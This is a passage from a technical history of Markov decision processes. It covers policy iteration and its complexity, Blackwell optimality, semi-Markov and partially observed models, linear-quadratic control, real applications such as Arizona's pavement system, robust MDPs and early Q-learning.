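Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)  for every state s′

Σ x(s, a) = 1, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint makes the system enter each state as often as it leaves it. D'Epenoux treated the discounted problem, for which one version of the program minimizes Σ v(s) subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + α Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action. Any v that meets these constraints is at least as large as the value function in every state, so the smallest such v is the value function.

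Dantzig's simplex method solves a linear program by moving from one corner of the set of allowed solutions to a neighbouring corner. In the taxi problem, a corner corresponds to a policy, and each move, or pivot, changes the action in one town. Dantzig's rule chooses the change that most increases Howard's test quantity. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* uses an equivalence between this rule and a variant of policy iteration for average reward. Howard's own method can change the action in every state in one round, which is why Grand-Clément describes it as a "block simplex" algorithm.

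Bricker's simplex run starts with a policy of radio calls in A, cruising in B and the stand in C, which has a gain of 8. Switching to the stand in B would improve the test quantity by 6. In A, switching to cruising would improve it by 3.5 and switching to the stand by 3. The simplex method changes only B, which raises the gain to 12.77. With the new values, the improvement in A is 8.48 for the stand and 3.11 for cruising, so the second pivot switches A to the stand and reaches the optimal policy.

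From the same start, Howard's method would change A and B together. It would have the driver cruise in A, because the old values don't reflect the change in B, and would need a second round to correct this. Both methods take two steps here, and Howard's has the higher gain after the first step, 13.15. In larger problems, Howard's method can need many such corrections.

### How many rounds?

The proof that policy iteration ends does not rule out its visiting every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Researchers have therefore looked for a polynomial bound on the number of rounds, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Zhong and Ye review the earlier results. In 2010 John Fearnley constructed average-reward problems on which Howard's algorithm takes exponentially many rounds, and in 2012 Romain Hollanders and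 colleagues extended this result to discounted problems.

In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed. The number of arithmetic operations is then bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the rewards and probabilities. This is compatible with the exponential examples because their discount factors move closer to 1 as the problems get larger. Ye's bound grows as the factor approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for average reward.

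Fearnley's examples also depend on random transitions. A deterministic problem can be drawn as a network of one-way edges, each with a reward. Every policy eventually repeats a cycle forever, and its gain is the average reward on that cycle. Thomas Dueholm Hansen conjectured in 2012 that Howard's algorithm never needs more rounds on these problems than there are edges.

Hansen and Uri Zwick had found deterministic examples in 2010 in which the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of states, but the rewards in those examples were exponentially large. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, achieved quadratic growth with small rewards. For any n, their problem has 2n states, (3n² + n)/2 edges and rewards no larger than (n + 1)², and takes (n² + 7n − 6)/2 rounds. When n = 10, the problem has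 20 states and 155 edges and takes 82 rounds.

Their n best circuits are loops from a state to itself, each slightly better than the one before. There is also a "deceleration lane", a chain of edges with larger rewards than the loops. The lane doesn't form a better circuit, because returning to its start requires an edge that earns nothing. But following the lane for longer keeps improving the test quantity, so the algorithm extends its routes along the lane by one state per round. It selects the next loop only when that improvement runs out. The other states then switch to routes that lead directly to this loop, and the algorithm starts extending routes along the lane again. Reaching the i-th loop from the previous one takes about i rounds, so the total for all n loops is about n²/2.

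### A policy that counts in binary

Zhong and Ye refuted Hansen's conjecture in September 2026. They constructed deterministic average-reward problems with at most four actions per state on which Howard's algorithm takes exponentially many rounds. During these rounds, the policies count upwards in binary.

The states form two rings. At each position, a route can take one of two branches, which stand for 0 and 1, so one circuit of the first ring spells a binary number with d digits. The second ring is three times as long and repeats the number three times. Zhong and Ye chose the rewards so that each number has a slightly higher average reward on the second ring than on the first, and the next number on the first ring has a slightly higher average still. With two digits, the order from lowest to highest is 00 on the first ring, 00 on the second, 01 on the first, 01 on the second, and so on.

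Each step in this order takes three rounds. In the first round, every state leads to the same circuit and has the same gain, so the algorithm compares test quantities. The rewards on the routes between the rings make it select every edge of the next circuit except the closing edge. In the second round, it selects that edge, so the policy contains both circuits. In the third, it redirects the states on the old ring to the new circuit, which has the higher gain. This removes the old circuit, and the process repeats in the other direction.

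A much better circuit exists throughout the count. On the second ring, the branches for 0 lose 16 at each position in the middle copy of the number and earn slightly more than 16 at each position in the last copy. A circuit with the same number in all three copies gets both or neither, so the large rewards cancel. The better circuit has zeros in the first and last copies and ones in the middle, which avoids the losses. It averages at least 8/9 per step, while the counting circuits all average less than 1/(6d). The algorithm does not form the better circuit while it counts, because it always writes the same number in all three copies.

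The problem has 44d states and 143d edges, or 880 states and 2,860 edges when d = 20. At that size, the gain from every state is still less than half of the best possible after more than six million rounds, so stopping early would not give a nearly optimal policy. For discounted deterministic problems, Zhong and Ye prove an exponential lower bound with only two actions per state.

They also prove that changing one state at a time avoids the problem. On deterministic average-reward problems, a version of Dantzig's rule that always makes the largest improvement finishes in polynomially many rounds. On one of their discounted examples with four digits, Dantzig's rule can go from 0000 through 1000, 1100 and 1110 to 1111, changing each digit only once. As in the taxi problem, Dantzig's rule recomputes the values after each change, whereas Howard's algorithm changes many states at once, using values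 that the other changes have made out of date.

### Speed in practice

Despite these results, Howard's algorithm is not slow in ordinary use. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison by Ali Dasdan in which it performed well against other algorithms for deterministic average-reward problems. This may be partly because policy iteration is equivalent to Newton's method for solving equations, as *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming* shows. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent, solves that linear equation exactly and repeats from the solution. In policy iteration, the linear equations of the current policy are the tangent to the Bellman equation. Newton's method usually converges fast once it is close to the solution, but the binary counter shows that getting close can take exponentially long.

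The hard deterministic examples with average reward also depend on very precise rewards. With d = 20, successive counting circuits differ in average reward by about four billionths. Zhong and Ye prove that Howard's algorithm needs only polynomially many rounds on such problems if all rewards are nonnegative whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of the number of states. According to Asadi and colleagues, Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra proved in 2024 that the algorithm's expected running time on deterministic problems is also polynomial when small random noise is added to the rewards. When transitions involve chance, however, the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial even with noise, as Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2023.

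## Markov decision processes at work in operations research and control, 1960 to the 1980s

Howard's algorithm searches only among stationary policies, which always prescribe the same action in a given state. The owner of a machine could instead alternate between two rules, take old breakdowns into account or toss a coin. In the 1960s David Blackwell, who had earlier studied when to stop inspecting, took up the question of whether such policies could earn more.

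### Why a stationary policy is enough

With a discount factor α below 1, the argument is short. Let V be the solution of the Bellman equation. Whatever the decision maker does in state s, and whatever happened earlier, the expected immediate reward plus α times the expected V of the next state is at most V(s), because V(s) is the largest such sum. Applying this n times shows that the first n stages bring at most

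V(s) − αⁿ E[V(sₙ)]

where sₙ is the state after n stages. The last term vanishes as n grows, so no policy of any kind earns more than V(s). A policy that always takes the maximizing action turns each inequality into an equality. It therefore earns exactly V(s), and it is stationary.

In *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965), Blackwell extended the theory to infinite sets of states. With bounded rewards and finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy still exists. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next. In the abstract for a 1970 paper, which Celebratio Mathematica reprints, Blackwell states that whenever an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is also optimal.

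### Policies for a patient decision maker

The best policy can depend on the discount factor. Suppose a contractor must choose between two jobs and will earn nothing else. The first pays 4 now and 10 in two years, and the second pays 13 in one year.

| Discount factor | First job, 4 + 10α² | Second job, 13α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 |

The two jobs are equal at 0.5 and 0.8. The first is better below 0.5 and above 0.8, and the second is better in between. Both have a gain of zero, so they cannot be ranked by average reward.

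Blackwell's 1962 paper treated the problem without discounting as the limit of discounted problems. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, as the first job is here. Such a policy also has the largest possible gain. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* why one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The value of a fixed policy solves linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in α. The values of two policies are therefore either identical or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many stationary policies, their order never changes beyond the last crossing. But *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites examples with infinitely many states in which no Blackwell-optimal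 policy exists.

In *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985) computed every discount factor at which the optimal policy changes for Howard's taxi driver, using a version of the problem without radio calls. Below 0.14, the driver should cruise in all three towns. From 0.14 he should use the stand in B, and from 0.52 he should also use the one in C. From 0.79 he should use the stand in all three towns, and this policy is Blackwell optimal.

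Anyone who knows the last threshold can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor above it. A policy that is optimal at a lower factor may not be Blackwell-optimal, as the contractor's second job shows at 0.6. Grand-Clément and Petrik bounded the threshold by treating it as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together, so the threshold must be some distance below 1.

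That distance can be tiny. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improved the bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They also review examples with n states and random transitions in which 1/(1 − α) at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million for 60 states. The computation required by value iteration grows roughly in proportion to this number. Linear programming scales better because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write α, and Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to obtain a polynomial-time method.

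### Stages of different lengths

In a semi-Markov process, the time until the next transition is random and may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The model suits a taxi driver who works fixed hours and so cares about profit per minute, not per trip. Howard extended policy iteration to this model in his 1964 paper, and noted that John de Cani, William Jewell and Paul Schweitzer had independently found some of the same results.

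Let τ(s, a) be the mean length of a stage and R(s, a) the expected reward during it. If g is now the gain per unit of time, the evaluation equation becomes

v(s) + gτ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The only change on the left is that the policy must earn g for each unit of time the stage takes. The shape of the distribution of times does not matter, because over many stages only the averages do. This simplification fails with discounting, because a reward's present value depends on when it arrives, and two distributions with the same mean can give different expected present values.

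In Howard's example, a machine earns 6 per unit of time under normal maintenance and runs for 1/5 of a unit on average before it breaks. Expensive maintenance cuts the earnings to 4 but extends the mean running time to 1/2. An inside crew needs 1/4 of a unit on average for a repair and costs 1 per unit of time. An outside crew needs 1/7 and costs 1.5. Restarting the machine costs 0.5 in either case. Dividing the profit of a full cycle by its length gives the gain of each policy:

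| Maintenance | Crew | Profit per cycle | Length of cycle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inside | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Outside | 0.49 | 0.34 | 1.42 |
| Expensive | Inside | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Expensive | Outside | 1.29 | 0.64 | 2.00 |

Policy iteration goes from the first row to the last in one step. Both choices that look worse per unit of time are better overall because they keep the machine running for a larger share of the time.

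Howard also used the model to recover a standard inventory formula. If customers arrive one at a time at an average rate λ, an order costs K, storage costs c per item and delivery is immediate, the best order quantity is about √(2Kλ/c). The formula holds for any distribution of the time between customers. With λ = 1, √(2Kλ/c) equals the gap between the two stock levels in the exponential example that Arrow, Harris and Marschak solved.

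For the taxi driver exercise, Bricker made up waiting and travel times for each town. Using the stand everywhere, which is best per trip, earns $13.34 in an average of 37.2 minutes, or $0.3583 a minute. Cruising in A and using the stand in B and C earns less per trip, but a trip that starts by cruising in A takes an average of 32.5 minutes, instead of 41.25 from the stand. This policy earns $0.3594 a minute, the highest rate of any policy. The difference is only about seven cents an hour and depends on the times Bricker chose.

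### When the state is hidden

An operator often cannot see whether a machine is faulty and must judge from its output. In 1965 the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed how to treat such problems, now called partially observed Markov decision processes. The decision maker replaces the hidden state with a probability distribution over the possible states and uses Bayes' rule to update that distribution after each observation.

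Suppose the operator thinks the machine is faulty with probability 0.2. A faulty machine makes a defective item with probability 0.6, and a sound one does so with probability 0.1. If the next item is defective, the probability of a fault becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

If the item is good, the probability of a fault falls to 0.08/0.80 = 0.1. If a sound machine develops a fault overnight with probability 0.1 and a faulty one stays faulty, the operator starts the next day with a fault probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 after a defective item, or 0.19 after a good one.

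The probability b of a fault summarizes everything in the record that is relevant to the future, so it has the Markov property even though the sequence of items does not. The Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + α Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) }

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the updated probability after each one. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick had used an equation of this form for inspecting a lot. Their lot stayed good or bad throughout, whereas here the hidden state can change and the operator's actions can change it.

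The resulting problem is much larger. With two hidden states, b can take any value in a continuous range, and 100 hidden states require a distribution with 99 free numbers. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik made exact calculation possible in 1973 by showing that, for a finite horizon, the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. A computer can store these functions instead of a grid, but their number may grow very fast with the horizon. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the general finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient exact algorithm very unlikely.

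### Steering a linear system

The Bellman equation has a simple solution in one important class of control problems, even when the state has many continuous variables. For example, x might be a ship's deviation from its course and u the helmsman's correction. The next deviation is cx + du, and each stage adds a penalty of qx² + mu², with q and m positive. The helmsman wants to minimize the total penalty, so the Bellman equation has a minimum instead of a maximum.

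With no stages left, the cost is zero. Suppose that with n − 1 stages left the least cost is kₙ₋₁x² for some number kₙ₋₁. Then

Vₙ(x) = minᵤ { qx² + mu² + kₙ₋₁(cx + du)² }

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = − [cdkₙ₋₁ / (m + d²kₙ₋₁)] x

The best correction is proportional to the deviation. Substituting it back shows that the least cost is again a multiple of x², with

kₙ = q + c²mkₙ₋₁ / (m + d²kₙ₋₁)

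This is the Riccati equation in one variable and discrete time. A recursion for a single number, k, replaces the search for a function V. If all four constants equal 1, the recursion gives k = 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618. Over a long horizon, the helmsman should therefore correct about 62 percent of the deviation at each stage.

Random waves do not change this rule. If they add an independent disturbance with mean zero and variance σ², the expected cost rises by kₙ₋₁σ², which does not depend on u. The long-run average cost is then 1.618σ² per stage.

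With several variables, k becomes a symmetric matrix. For the aircraft with six state variables, whose grid needed a trillion entries, 21 numbers specify the matrix. Linear dynamics and quadratic costs thus avoid the curse of dimensionality, but the quadratic form no longer holds once the rudder's angle is limited.

Bellman had noticed the role of the Riccati equation but published little about it. In the passages that Dreyfus reprinted, Bellman recalled saving the topic for a doctoral student, who decided not to pursue it. Meanwhile, Rudolf Kalman and others noticed it too and published their results.

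### Models and decisions

Howard (1966), in *Dynamic Programming*, gave investment and maintenance as typical uses and thought examples were "as numerous as the fields of man's endeavor." Many research papers followed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview for Markov Decision Processes in Queues and Networks*, trace the use of Markov decision processes to control queues back to two papers from 1967, and their bibliography has more than 340 entries. Subjects in this research include how many customers to admit, how fast to serve them and which server should take the next one. These papers are not in themselves evidence that anyone ran a real queue this way.

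The British operations researcher Douglas John White looked for Markov decision models whose results had affected real decisions. In *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1985), he reported few whose results had been implemented, although a growing number of people were using the model to describe practical problems. He published more cases in 1988. His broader 1993 survey classified papers partly by whether they used real data. Companies may have used the method without publishing, so White probably missed some cases. Even so, his findings give little support to Howard's optimism about the method's actual, rather than possible, uses.

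One of the best-documented successes is Arizona's highway maintenance system, which Kamal Golabi, Ram Kulkarni and George Way described in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (1982). It recommended maintenance for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. In its Markov decision process, each state described the condition of a stretch of road, and the actions ranged from routine maintenance to resurfacing. The designers used linear programming to find the cheapest policy that kept enough of the network in good condition.

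A small example shows why linear programming suited the task. Suppose routine maintenance costs 1 per mile each year and a good mile turns bad with probability 0.1. A bad mile stays bad unless the department resurfaces it, which costs 20 and makes it good the next year. The cheapest policy is never to resurface, so the department needs a standard, such as requiring 80 percent of miles to be good. This standard adds one constraint to the linear program, on the long-run shares x(s, a). With 80 percent of miles good, 8 percent of the network turns bad each year, so the department must resurface 8 percent of the network, or 40 percent of the bad miles. The average cost is 0.92 + 0.08 × 20 = 2.52 per mile. The policy resurfaces only some of the identical bad miles, which is natural for a network but would be odd for one machine.

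Golabi and his co-authors estimated that the system saved $14 million in its first year, 1980–81, or nearly a third of the state's budget for preserving roads. They forecast another $101 million in savings over the next four years. Both figures come from people who built or used the system. A highway department was unusually well suited to the method, because thousands of similar miles of road supplied data on how roads wear.

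### Unknown probabilities

Most users have less data. Howard ended his 1964 paper by conceding that such models are useful in practice only if someone can supply the numbers. He said his group was studying how to make decisions when the numbers are uncertain.

When the machine is in bad order, its owner can patch or overhaul it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The 0.8 probability that an overhaul succeeds might be estimated from eight successes in ten attempts, but that record is also compatible with a true probability of about 0.5. If the probability is 0.8, always overhauling is worth 72 starting in bad order, compared with 63.5 for always patching. If it is 0.5, overhauling is worth only 61.6, so patching would be better.

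A robust Markov decision process replaces each uncertain set of transition probabilities with a range of possibilities, and the decision maker maximizes the reward in the worst case. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ min { r(s, a) + α Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

where the minimum is over all distributions p that the range for s and a allows. If success probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 are possible, the robust owner patches. This secures an extra 1.9 in the worst case but gives up 8.5 if the original estimate was right.

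In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied an inventory problem with an uncertain demand distribution. Garud Iyengar, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed the general robust theory in papers published in 2005. The equation above needs an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst case in one state and action does not restrict the worst case in another. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément explains the rectangular problem as a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities, which makes it similar to Shapley's stochastic games.

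Rectangularity can make a policy too cautious. For example, if a delivery of spare parts suits either one machine or the other, a rectangular model still allows the parts to be wrong for both at once. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes how restricting the opponent's choices makes the result less pessimistic but harder to compute.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a single linear program can solve the rectangular problem exactly when linear constraints describe the ranges. They wrote out a fixed number of rounds of robust policy iteration as linear constraints, with enough rounds to guarantee the optimum, because writing the robust Bellman equation directly as constraints can give a nonconvex problem, which is much harder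 to solve. For a fixed discount factor, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the problem. They also proved strongly polynomial bounds for robust policy iteration with several common kinds of range, including upper and lower limits on each probability. The user still has to decide how wide the ranges should be.

### Too many states

Even with better data, a large state space could make a problem hard to solve. Hordijk and colleagues gave Howard's car-replacement problem as a test of what computers could handle in 1985. It has only 40 states, but their method for finding the best policy at every discount factor needed a table of 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They thought a mainframe could probably manage this, but recommended exploiting the problem's structure instead.

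Another approach is to approximate the value function with a formula with few unknown coefficients. A general quadratic function of six variables has 28 coefficients, which a computer can fit to values calculated at a sample of states. Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proposed approximations of this kind in 1959, and Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann combined them with linear programming and policy iteration in 1985.

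If the approximation is wrong by at most e in every state, choosing the actions that look best under it loses at most 2αe/(1 − α) compared with the optimal policy. An error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 18 when α = 0.9, and up to 198 when α = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long horizons, where planning ahead matters most. It also requires a bound on the error in every state, which is hard to obtain when the computer can visit only a small sample of states.

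In the late 1980s, researchers in machine learning kept the model and the Bellman equation but stopped requiring the transition probabilities. In his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each stage, the learner moves this estimate part of the way towards r + α maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. For the machine with values of 82 and 72, an overhaul gives a target of 73.8 if it succeeds and 64.8 if it fails. Over many overhauls, about 80 percent succeed, so the average target is 72, the value that Howard's equations give with known probabilities. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that learning from samples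 converges more slowly and depends on trying every action often enough. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally does at least as well where it is feasible.
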